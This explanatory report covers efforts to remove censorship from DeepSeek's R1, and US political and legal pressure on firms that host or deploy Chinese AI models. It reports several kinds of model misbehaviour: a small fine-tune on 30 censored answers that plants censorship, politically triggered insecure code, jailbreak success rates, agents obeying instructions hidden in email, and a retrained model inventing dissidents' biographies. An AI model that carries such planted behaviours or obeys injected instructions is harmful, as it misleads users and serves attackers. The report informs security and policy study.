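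### Outside tests of R1 1776

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tested Perplexity's free version soon after its release. It reported in *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) that the model's answers were more nuanced in English but had changed little in Chinese. When asked in Chinese about Taiwan, the model still described the island as an "inalienable part of China". On Xinjiang, it praised the Chinese government and dismissed reports of human rights abuses as false accusations.

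Perplexity's way of running the model may explain some of this. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 with its weights stored in 16 bits and in 8 bits. Companies often quantise a model, storing each weight in fewer bits, to reduce memory use and running costs.

The researchers used the model itself to find forbidden topics, rather than a fixed list of questions. They started it off on a list of topics it would not discuss, let it continue, and used each new topic to find more. They then tried several new requests about each topic and counted it as forbidden if the model refused at least half of them.

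The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, human rights and the Covid-19 pandemic, while the 16-bit version refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version gave no reasoning and said it could not answer, much as the original R1 does.

Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship through Perplexity's paid API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API ran the quantised version, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one during development. Perplexity fixed the censorship problem by 8 April 2025.

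The China Media Project ran its tests before the fix, so it may have been using a quantised model. That would not fully explain its results, because the quantised model Rager and colleagues studied also refused in English. Microsoft's test in 11 languages suggests the retraining worked in languages other than English. Perplexity probably removed most of the censorship from the model it tested, then sold customers a version that had regained some of that censorship.

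Anyone who downloads a compressed copy could face the same risk. Hugging Face has listed 12 quantised versions of the full R1 1776 and 18 of the smaller model. A company that runs one of these needs to test its own copy rather than rely on Perplexity's results.

Naseh and colleagues found that R1 1776 censored none of their English prompts. They also asked two OpenAI models to compare its answers to 600 of those prompts with answers they had induced the original R1 to give. One model rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08, both of which one of the judging models rated false.

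The percentages deserve some caution because the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method of getting answers from R1, and they relied on AI judges. The Qin example still shows that a model can learn to speak freely about dissidents while inventing their biographies, which a test for evasion alone would count as a success.

### How much of the original behaviour survives

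The quantisation result suggests that Perplexity's retraining suppressed R1's censorship without entirely erasing it. Retraining may change the weights only slightly, in which case rounding them could undo some of the change. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly argues that R1's censorship is neither a superficial layer that can be removed cleanly nor a permanent part of the model.

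Research suggests that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 acquired its sensitivity to political questions about China during post-training, when developers teach a base model, already trained on a large body of text, to follow instructions. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained the base model to match the post-trained model's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no such failure. If R1's censorship also arose in post-training, more post-training should be able to change it.

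China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) argues that Chinese rules on training data favour official sources, and that this affects answers even on subjects that people in China can discuss freely. R1 tends to treat official figures on natural disasters as infallible, for example, and to portray the government's response as humane and effective. Perplexity started from a list of censored topics, so its training and tests could easily have missed this kind of bias.

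A list of topics may also miss some refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares ten models and finds that the Chinese ones are more likely to refuse requests about China than otherwise identical requests about other countries. They are especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. The experiments could not distinguish restrictions in the weights from those a provider adds.

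Refusals also vary with language, as NIST found with Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered political questions factually in English refused or steered the conversation when researchers asked in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed answers to all 32 questions in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese. A Western firm that tests only in English could approve a model that gives Chinese-speaking customers the Communist Party's line.

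Models trained on R1's answers can also pick up its censorship. Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, trained one such model, and the China Media Project found that it urged respect for differing perspectives on Taiwan before insisting that the island was Chinese territory. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and just 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science changed little, so good benchmark scores are not evidence that a model is free of censorship.

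Retraining can also introduce new censorship. The Indian company Ola appears to have adapted R1 to answer questions about China but refuse to criticise Narendra Modi's government, according to the China Media Project.

### Open answers and protection against misuse

Perplexity has a good case that uncensored answers are valuable in themselves. People use its product to find things out, and a search company that repeats Beijing's account of Xinjiang is failing its customers. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, makes a broader version of this argument in *An Export We Don’t Want*. It tested ten commercial models with requests for satirical poems and protest flyers about governments around the world, and found that restrictive laws in one country were linked to limits on what people elsewhere could get from the models.

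There is fairly weak evidence for the concern that training a model to refuse less on politics will make it refuse less on everything. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* suggests that political refusals work differently from other refusals. Chinese models refused to discuss Tiananmen however mild the question, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 grew more reluctant as requests became more extreme. Retraining could plausibly change political refusals without much effect on the others.

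Perplexity's models became somewhat more permissive. The quantised model that Rager and colleagues tested answered questions on drug use and academic cheating, which DeepSeek's version refused, but it still refused questions on weapons, fraud and self-harm. Llama, on which both models are based, also answered the drug and cheating questions, so the loss of safeguards was limited.

Some of the apparent safety of Chinese models may also be censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help spread false political claims, and Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. The researchers then ran a test with 50 factual claims critical of China and concluded that political censorship accounted for part of the apparent caution of the two Chinese developers' models. This might help explain why R1 1776 did worse than R1 on misinformation in Microsoft's test, since a model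 that no longer avoids politics will write more true things about China, and perhaps more false ones.

The larger problem is that R1 already had weak safeguards, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) attributes to a lack of extensive safety training. Even if Perplexity had left them all intact, its version would still have been easy to misuse.

Microsoft's results show that a firm can work on both problems at once, and academic researchers have tackled misuse separately. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes versions of R1 that researchers retrained to refuse harmful requests. In one example, a user asks about ways of executing a person. DeepSeek's model lists historical and current methods, and the retrained model refuses. The researchers present this as an improvement, but a student writing about capital punishment might have a legitimate use for the answer. Safety training can remove useful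 answers, so a retrainer has to test for that too.

Firms have more to gain in public from removing a model's political censorship than from making it refuse harmful requests. Anyone can ask a chatbot about Tiananmen Square and post a screenshot of the answer, while few people will post a successful request for help with a chemical weapon. Perplexity addressed the criticism that the public could most easily check. GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, likewise advertised access to "previously restricted information" when it announced MAI-DS-R1, and did not mention that the model was also less likely to help with harmful requests.

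Nvidia offered R1 to businesses through its own software, and the China Media Project found no sign that Nvidia had retrained the model. The trial version described Taiwan's unification with China as a trend that no force could prevent. Nvidia leaves it to developers to adapt the model, according to its documentation, and the company declined to comment.

### What became of the two models

Perplexity still offered R1 1776 through its API in July 2025, according to UiPath's *Release notes*. By November 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, listed the model with no price or provider (OpenRouter's *Perplexity*). The weights were still on Hugging Face in late 2025. Perplexity continued to sell Sonar Reasoning Pro, a search model that OpenRouter describes as powered by R1.

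Microsoft's version attracted much less interest. Hugging Face has shown 284 downloads in a month for MAI-DS-R1 and 57,030 for R1 1776, though the counts may come from different months. No provider has served Microsoft's model through OpenRouter since 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI*.

Microsoft retired MAI-DS-R1 from its catalogue on 27 February 2026 and suggested that customers replace it with any DeepSeek model there. In June, Microsoft listed newer models from DeepSeek and Moonshot on Azure, but no retrained versions of them. A customer who followed the advice would have lost the benefit of Microsoft's retraining. They also could not assume that DeepSeek had fixed the political problem itself, because the China Media Project found that stock answers had increased sharply after DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1.

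## Who has pressed hosts and deployers, and how they responded

When Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1 in early 2025, much of the criticism of the model came from users, journalists and researchers, while Congress was looking at DeepSeek itself. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which recommended tighter export controls on chips and a ban on federal agencies buying or using Chinese AI models, according to CyberScoop. Neither measure would have stopped a private American company from using R1.

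A year later, the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began questioning American companies that used Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then discussed requiring such companies to identify themselves, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed that cloud hosts test Chinese models before offering them.

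| Who applied pressure | To whom | Demand | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee chairmen, April and July 2026 | Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash | Documents and briefings | None named in the letter to Airbnb |
| CNAS, June 2026 | American hosts and other distributors | Test models from adversary countries and publish the results before hosting them | None |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, July 2026 | Chinese developers, and possibly companies that use their models | Stop stealing, or using, American technology | Sanctions on developers; nothing specific for users |
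| DHS, October 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | Keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems | A binding order, for agencies only |
| Treasury and OSTP, November 2026 | Companies that use Chinese models | Disclose the fact on their websites | Bad publicity, if the plan becomes a rule |
| House committee chairmen, November 2026 | Federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure | Keep Chinese models out of government work and high-risk functions | Exclusion from that work, if the government adopts the proposal |

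### The letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the Select Committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere on 29 April 2026. They gave Airbnb two weeks to answer eight requests for information and asked for an in-person briefing a week after that (Select Committee and House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

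The chairmen asked which Chinese models Airbnb used or had tried, and whether it accessed them through the developer's API, ran them itself or paid another company to run them. They requested any security tests of the weights, any audits for backdoors and, if Airbnb had not audited a model, anything its staff had written about that decision. They also requested internal comparisons of Chinese and other models, and monthly figures for the customer data that Chinese models had processed.

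These requests would have been uncomfortable for a company that had adopted Qwen casually. The chairmen told Airbnb to preserve its records and raise any concerns promptly, but they made no threats and did not mention subpoenas, which House committees can issue.

They objected to Chinese models' censorship, weak safeguards and exposure of data. Most of their evidence concerned DeepSeek. They cited jailbreak tests by the US government and a test by the networking company Cisco in which every attack on DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. They also cited the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that politically sensitive terms in a prompt made DeepSeek's models more likely to write insecure code.

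Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen. The chairmen argued that Alibaba has to follow the same censorship rules as DeepSeek, so Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities". This argument is convincing for political censorship but much less so for jailbreaks, because a model's resistance to them depends largely on its developer's safety training. CrowdStrike's finding also matters more to Anysphere, whose customers write software, than to Airbnb, which answers questions about bookings.

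The data argument applied to companies that send prompts to a developer's API. The chairmen acknowledged that running a model on infrastructure the company controls is different, and asked Airbnb which it did.

In their letter to Anysphere, the chairmen wrote more about dependence, warning that software across the American economy, government and defence industry could come to rely on Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Jones identifies market competition as another key issue in the inquiry, because American developers lose business when Cursor builds on a free model from Beijing.

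In April the chairmen told Airbnb that American firms using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". Their tone had changed by the last week of July, when they wrote to DoorDash. They accepted that a company might choose a Chinese model for good reasons, including its abilities, its price and the freedom to customise it, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses and for better American alternatives.

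The chairmen had held what they called productive discussions with Airbnb and Anysphere in the meantime. Those talks may well have softened the chairmen's position. If so, the companies had at least as much influence on the committees as the reverse.

### The companies' answers

All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS. Airbnb said its Qwen assistant handled about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. A second customised version of Qwen summarised roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

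Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already explained the choice publicly, calling Qwen "fast and cheap". In November 2026 the company was more guarded, saying that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used a limited number of Chinese models through approved American service providers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb gave no figures for "overwhelmingly". The two uses it described to the committees total about 330,000 tasks a day, which suggests that its use of Chinese models is more than marginal, although its American models may handle far more tasks.

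DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tried or at least downloaded models from six or more Chinese companies. It had put 25 families of Chinese models into use and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. A family can include several versions of a model, so the number of models may be higher.

DoorDash also estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. IANS put this estimate in the first sentence of its story, but DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. DoorDash's figures imply minimum spending of only $125,000 (twenty-five families at $5,000 each), and it could have spent far more than that without depending on any of them.

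The committees' best example of hidden use was Composer 2, a coding model that Anysphere released in March 2026. Anysphere said it performed about as well as the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. The company had built it on a model from Moonshot, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A bank that had banned Chinese models could have been using one through Anysphere's Cursor without knowing.

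The three companies used Chinese models for similar reasons. The models were cheap, good enough and easy to adapt, and running them on American servers kept customers' data away from the developer. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, was more critical, saying that companies would always ignore security for a lower upfront cost. "Always" seems too strong. The committees obtained internal evaluation records in their inquiry, so at least some of these firms had examined the models before or while using them.

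### The joint report

The chairmen published their findings on 20 November 2026 in a 50-page report with a classified annex. They presented the three companies as examples of a wider trend. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of the report, found no accusation that any of the three had broken the law.

The chairmen mainly feared dependence, and they compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

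The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee also argued that China is deliberately encouraging this dependence. They cited an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state researchers who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investors and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Once foreign companies rely on the models, the developers could raise prices or withhold the newest versions.

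DoorDash's evidence only partly fits this account. A company that can replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately is in a much better position than a rural carrier with Huawei radios on its towers. But DoorDash knew which models it was using, while a company that buys Cursor or another product containing a renamed model may not know it has anything to replace.

The chairmen added several security concerns. American agencies had found that leading Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The chairmen also cited public reports that an attacker had breached several large South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek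 model. Chinese military buyers had also asked for systems that included DeepSeek.

These concerns are more serious than anything the committees found at Airbnb, but pressing Airbnb would do little to address them. Removing Qwen from a help desk would not stop a criminal from using DeepSeek to attack a bank, and the Chinese military can use DeepSeek whether or not DoorDash does. The concern about distillation is more relevant to deployers, because using the resulting models helps make them popular, though Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the developers nothing.

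The report's 12 recommendations fall under five headings, from building American alternatives to working with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes several of them. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the federal ban would include a narrow process for waivers.

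The chairmen also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and their origins. This would be a good remedy for the problem with Composer 2, because customers could have seen Moonshot's name and decided whether it mattered, without waiting for an outsider to discover the model's origin.

Smalley, IANS and Bot Mutiny describe no recommendation that cloud hosts filter or delist a Chinese model. The committees sent their letters to companies that build products with the models, not to Microsoft or Amazon. American hosting helped these companies defend themselves, because the committees accepted that it greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Airbnb referred in its November statement to "approved US-based service providers", and the public criticism was directed at Airbnb, not at those providers.

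Some of the recommendations could still affect hosts. A deployer that has to list the models in its product will need accurate information from the host, including when it replaces one version with another. A ban in federal contract work could also matter a great deal to Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell to the government, depending on whether it covered all their business or only the systems they provide to agencies.

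On the day of the report, the chairmen urged President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. American open-weight models already exist, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines. But the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the independent ranking that the committees used, according to Bot Mutiny. For now, a company that gives up Qwen has to accept a weaker model or pay more for a closed one.

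### Pressure from the Trump administration

In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury and OSTP had discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, a more direct measure than the committees had recommended. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

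Such a rule would have forced Anysphere to reveal Composer 2's origins at launch. It would have changed little for Airbnb, because Chesky had already named and praised Qwen, which suggests that he did not expect customers to object. A "name and shame" policy depends on customers caring, and Airbnb customers seeking a refund may not care much which company trained the chatbot.

Bessent had made a stronger threat in July, when he said the administration could sanction Chinese developers found to have stolen American intellectual property and suggested it might pressure companies that use Chinese AI. "You can't use counterfeit goods," he said, according to OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. A sanction on Alibaba or Moonshot could be far more serious for Airbnb or Cursor than a notice on a website. The administration had not carried out the threat when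 Reuters reported the disclosure plan.

The government has been firmer about its own computers than about those of private companies. In October, DHS banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Most of the official pressure on private companies so far has consisted of questions, warnings and publicity.

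### CNAS's proposal for hosts

CNAS made the proposal that bears most directly on Azure and Bedrock. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) recommends that the Commerce Department set guidelines for companies in the United States that host, distribute or manage access to models from "foreign adversary entities". Before hosting a model, a company would test it for backdoors, political bias, weak protection against misuse, and vulnerability to jailbreaks and to hostile instructions hidden in its input. The company would then publish the results and describe its own safeguards, also before hosting the model.

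Publication is meant to let customers compare hosts. When Microsoft listed R1, it said the model had undergone rigorous testing but published no results. Under Remler's proposal, a buyer could have compared how often jailbreaks succeeded against R1 on Azure and on Bedrock. A host with better safeguards would have evidence to advertise, while a host that had done little would have to admit it or stay silent.

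Remler expects hosts to object that this would make them less competitive. He answers that common guidelines would let them act together, and that customers would lose far more trust in a host that became a channel for espionage or sabotage than in one that offered fewer models. His first argument is stronger. If Microsoft alone delayed a new DeepSeek model for testing, its customers could rent it from Amazon that week. If both waited, neither would lose many customers to the other, though both might lose some to a foreign host.

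Timing would still be a problem, because R1 reached both Azure and AWS within about ten days of its release. Remler recommends separately that the Commerce Department publish its own risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours, and that Congress give the testing centre, CAISI, $10 million to $20 million a year for this work. Hosts could use those assessments as a starting point. But when he wrote, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model came out.

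The proposal is also harder to apply to some distributors than to others. Microsoft could test the few dozen Chinese models it sells. Hugging Face distributes huge numbers of user-modified models and could not realistically test every altered copy of Qwen before allowing it on the site. Remler does not explain how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one. Composer 2, for example, has a Chinese base and an American developer, so a host might reasonably argue that the guidelines did not cover it.

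A further objection is that guidelines limited to adversary countries would let a host sell open models from Meta or Mistral without publishing anything, even though those models can be misused too. Testing every open model would be more expensive, but it would give customers a fairer comparison and make the guidelines harder to dismiss as protectionism.

CNAS, a national-security organisation, shares an interest in jailbreaks and misuse with AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the report, though CNAS says its donors have no control over its conclusions. Remler criticises the Western AI community for concentrating its most rigorous research almost entirely on American developers, and says this has given Chinese ones "a free pass". He proposes extending that scrutiny to the American companies that sell Chinese models, but he considers this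 a first step and also wants tougher measures, such as tighter export controls.

### What hosts added and withdrew

Hosts kept adding Chinese models throughout this period. AWS and Azure both offered R1 by the end of January 2025. Later that year Amazon added four Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 to Bedrock. It presented them as additions to a wide choice of open models from companies including Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and mentioned Chinese only as a language that Qwen handles well. Luis Wang, a Bedrock director, said many customers loved using open models and that no single model would suit every purpose. One customer, the cryptocurrency site CoinMarketCap, was already using R1 to analyse its market data.

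By May 2026, shortly after the first House letters, AWS was using *Let AI Power Your Global Ambitions* to promote newer models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu to companies expanding abroad. AWS included Zhipu even though the company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it. AWS also told customers there that its common API makes switching between models almost free. If this is true, Bedrock's customers can abandon a Chinese model about as easily as they adopted it, which weakens the chairmen's comparison with Huawei in their case.

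| Period | Pressure | Hosts' catalogues |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | European regulators act against DeepSeek's app; the Select Committee publishes *DeepSeek Unmasked* | Azure and AWS add R1; Microsoft adds its own retrained version |
| May to December 2025 | The US government publishes poor safety results for DeepSeek's models | AWS adds Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1; Azure adds an update of R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
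| January to August 2026 | House chairmen write to three companies; CNAS publishes its proposal | AWS and Azure add newer Chinese models; Microsoft retires its version of R1, then the original |
| September to December 2026 | DHS bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems; the chairmen publish their report | AWS closes R1 to new customers |

The withdrawals look routine, since AWS is retiring R1 alongside American and European models. Microsoft sent users of its retrained R1 to other DeepSeek models, which a host giving in to political pressure would probably not have done.

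Microsoft has been stricter with its own staff than with its customers. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app, because of concerns about data going to China and about propaganda. Microsoft was selling R1 through Azure at the time. A copy of R1 on Azure sends nothing to DeepSeek, so selling it was consistent with the concern about data. It was less consistent with the concern about propaganda, because R1's political answers come largely from its weights and Microsoft's retrained version was optional.

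### DeepSeek V4 and Copilot Cowork

In June 2026 Microsoft went further and considered putting a DeepSeek model inside one of its own products, Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks for office workers, such as preparing a report from emails and files. *Copilot Cowork* (Berry, 2026) describes the agent as working in the background and pausing for the user's approval before it acts. Microsoft launched it worldwide on 16 June. The same day, according to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026), the company said it was exploring a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper alternative to the OpenAI and Anthropic models that powered the agent.

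The reason was cost. An agent may call a model many times to complete one task, and some customers were running hundreds of tasks a week. Microsoft decided it could not offer unlimited use and began charging by consumption. Gizchina's *Microsoft Eyes DeepSeek V4 as Copilot Cowork Costs Spike* (2026) puts the price of Anthropic's latest flagship at about $50 per million tokens, roughly 57 times the $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

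That comparison probably exaggerates the saving. Cowork offered Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 at launch, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and Microsoft had reportedly excluded Claude Fable 5 because of concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data. Microsoft would also have to pay for the computers that ran V4. Even so, the saving could be large enough for Microsoft to accept considerable political embarrassment.

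Microsoft tried to answer criticism in advance, telling Axios that a DeepSeek model would be optional for customers and run entirely on Azure, with their data under Azure's usual protections. It had also fine-tuned the model and added safeguards, including changes meant to reduce bias. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft DeepSeek* that the plan came just as Washington was cracking down on foreign AI.

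The promise to reduce bias addressed a complaint that has little to do with most office work. Instructions hidden in an incoming email are a greater danger to an agent such as Cowork. Remler notes that in the US government's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. Those tests came before V4, and Microsoft's added safeguards may have helped, but Microsoft gave Axios no results when it described the changes.

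Microsoft promised a decision within weeks. It announced that the cheaper option would be Cowork 1, a model that Directions on Microsoft described as developed by Microsoft and hosted on Azure. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* reported that the company was testing open models besides DeepSeek and had designed Cowork to keep the model separate from the software that organises its work. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft moved some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own MAI models in July.

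*Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by October, Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook sent tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Its description does not mention DeepSeek, but this does not settle whether Microsoft used V4. Cowork is a separate feature, and a fine-tuned DeepSeek model sold as Cowork 1 could easily be listed as Microsoft's own. Anysphere had sold Composer 2 in much the same way.

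### Which changes came from pressure

Pressure from the House committees produced the documents and briefings, and much of what the public knows about how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. It probably also led Airbnb to change its emphasis. Its chief executive had praised Qwen as fast and cheap, but the company later issued a statement about how little it relies on Chinese models. Airbnb had not stopped using Qwen, though, and it confirmed in the same statement that it still ran Chinese models seven months after the first letter.

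Anysphere disclosed Composer 2's base model because an outside developer had identified it. The developer did so before the chairmen wrote to the company, and the discovery may have prompted their letter.

Hosts show some signs of responding to criticism, mostly in how they present and modify Chinese models. Microsoft retrained R1 after public complaints about the model's censorship, warned customers that it was less safe than other models, and promised similar changes to V4 before anyone in Washington had demanded them. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to act, because a bank is more likely to buy a Chinese model that Microsoft has modified and put on American servers, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to criticism.

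If Microsoft did choose another model for Cowork, political risk is one possible reason, but so are quality, price and the wish to use its own MAI models. Pressure may also have had effects that outsiders cannot see. A company that decided against Qwen after reading the letter to Airbnb would have had no reason to announce it, and host catalogues would not show the decision.

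## What the law requires of those who host or modify the models

An American company can legally rent DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models to private customers. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* quotes a July 2026 CNBC report that some government departments had banned Chinese models but American companies remained free to adopt them. The restrictions the federal government has added since then apply to its own computers and suppliers.

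Hosts and retrainers can still take on legal duties, mostly when they sell to a government, retrain a model so heavily that the law treats them as its maker, or send technology to a blacklisted developer.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What a host or retrainer must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek technology in their purchases or systems | Nothing for its private customers | In force |
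| Federal supply-chain clause | Government contractors | Supplying or using a banned product in contract work | Keep it out of that work and report any it finds | In force |
| General Services Administration AI clause | Companies selling AI to agencies | A language model that handles government data | Meet the contract's terms and report serious violations | In force since October, in contracts that include it |
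| Entity List | Anyone exporting to a listed company | Sending it items under US export control | Get a licence to export; nothing for hosting published weights | In force |
| Commerce's power over foreign-adversary technology | Parties to a transaction that Commerce restricts | A Commerce order or rule | Nothing until Commerce acts | In force, but not used against open-weight models |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Any model from a foreign adversary | Nothing for its private customers | Proposal |
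| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers, including firms that modify a model heavily | Placing a model on the EU market | Nothing as a mere host; documentation and copyright duties as a provider | In force; fines possible since August |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the very largest models | Training above a compute threshold | Nothing as a host | In force |
| California AB 2013 | Developers and firms that substantially modify a system | Offering generative AI to Californians | Publish a summary of the training data | In force |
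| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the very largest models | Training above a compute threshold | Nothing as a host | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The Homeland Security order

The order against DeepSeek is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 procurement law that set up a council to identify suppliers that endanger national security. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the council only makes recommendations. DHS decides whether to impose them on civilian agencies, the Pentagon on defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence on the intelligence agencies.

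DHS dated its order 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order in detail. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must exclude their products from approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems.

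The phrase about third parties matters most to hosts. If an agency rents R1 or V4 from Azure, the model runs on Microsoft's computers and DeepSeek receives nothing. Most of the dangers DHS describes then do not apply, because they concern servers in China, personal data collected at sign-up, and flaws in the iPhone app. But DHS also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", a risk that applies wherever they run.

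The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article on a machine-written news site, reports that the order never uses the word "weights" or defines "implementations", so agencies have to interpret the wording themselves. A broad reading seems better because R1 is a DeepSeek product whichever company runs it, and an assistant built on R1 is clearly a third-party service that uses DeepSeek's technology. An agency could argue that the order is really about data going to China, but few government lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

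On this reading, the order also covers Perplexity's R1 1776. The order does not cover Qwen or Kimi, because it names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. An agency could replace R1 with another Chinese model that has similar weaknesses and still comply.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviews the requests. If the period began on 24 July, it ended almost a month before DHS published the order. The notice does not explain how to count the days.

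Enforcement may also be difficult. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party implementations as a major tracking challenge. For example, Cursor's customers did not know at first that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model.

None of this requires Microsoft or Amazon to withdraw DeepSeek from their general catalogues. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) confirms that the order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

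### Companies that work for the government

A software company might use a coding assistant built on DeepSeek while writing a payments system for the Department of Agriculture. The DHS order is addressed to the department, but a standard clause in federal contracts extends such orders to contractors. A contractor may not supply a banned product or use one to perform the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Crowell's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that a contractor that finds a banned product must tell the contracting officer within three business days and report what it has done in response within ten.

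The company would therefore have to stop using the assistant for the department's software. The rule is less clear about whether its recruiters could use DeepSeek to summarise job applications. National Law Review notes that contractors can only speculate about what counts as prohibited "use" until the government clarifies the rule.

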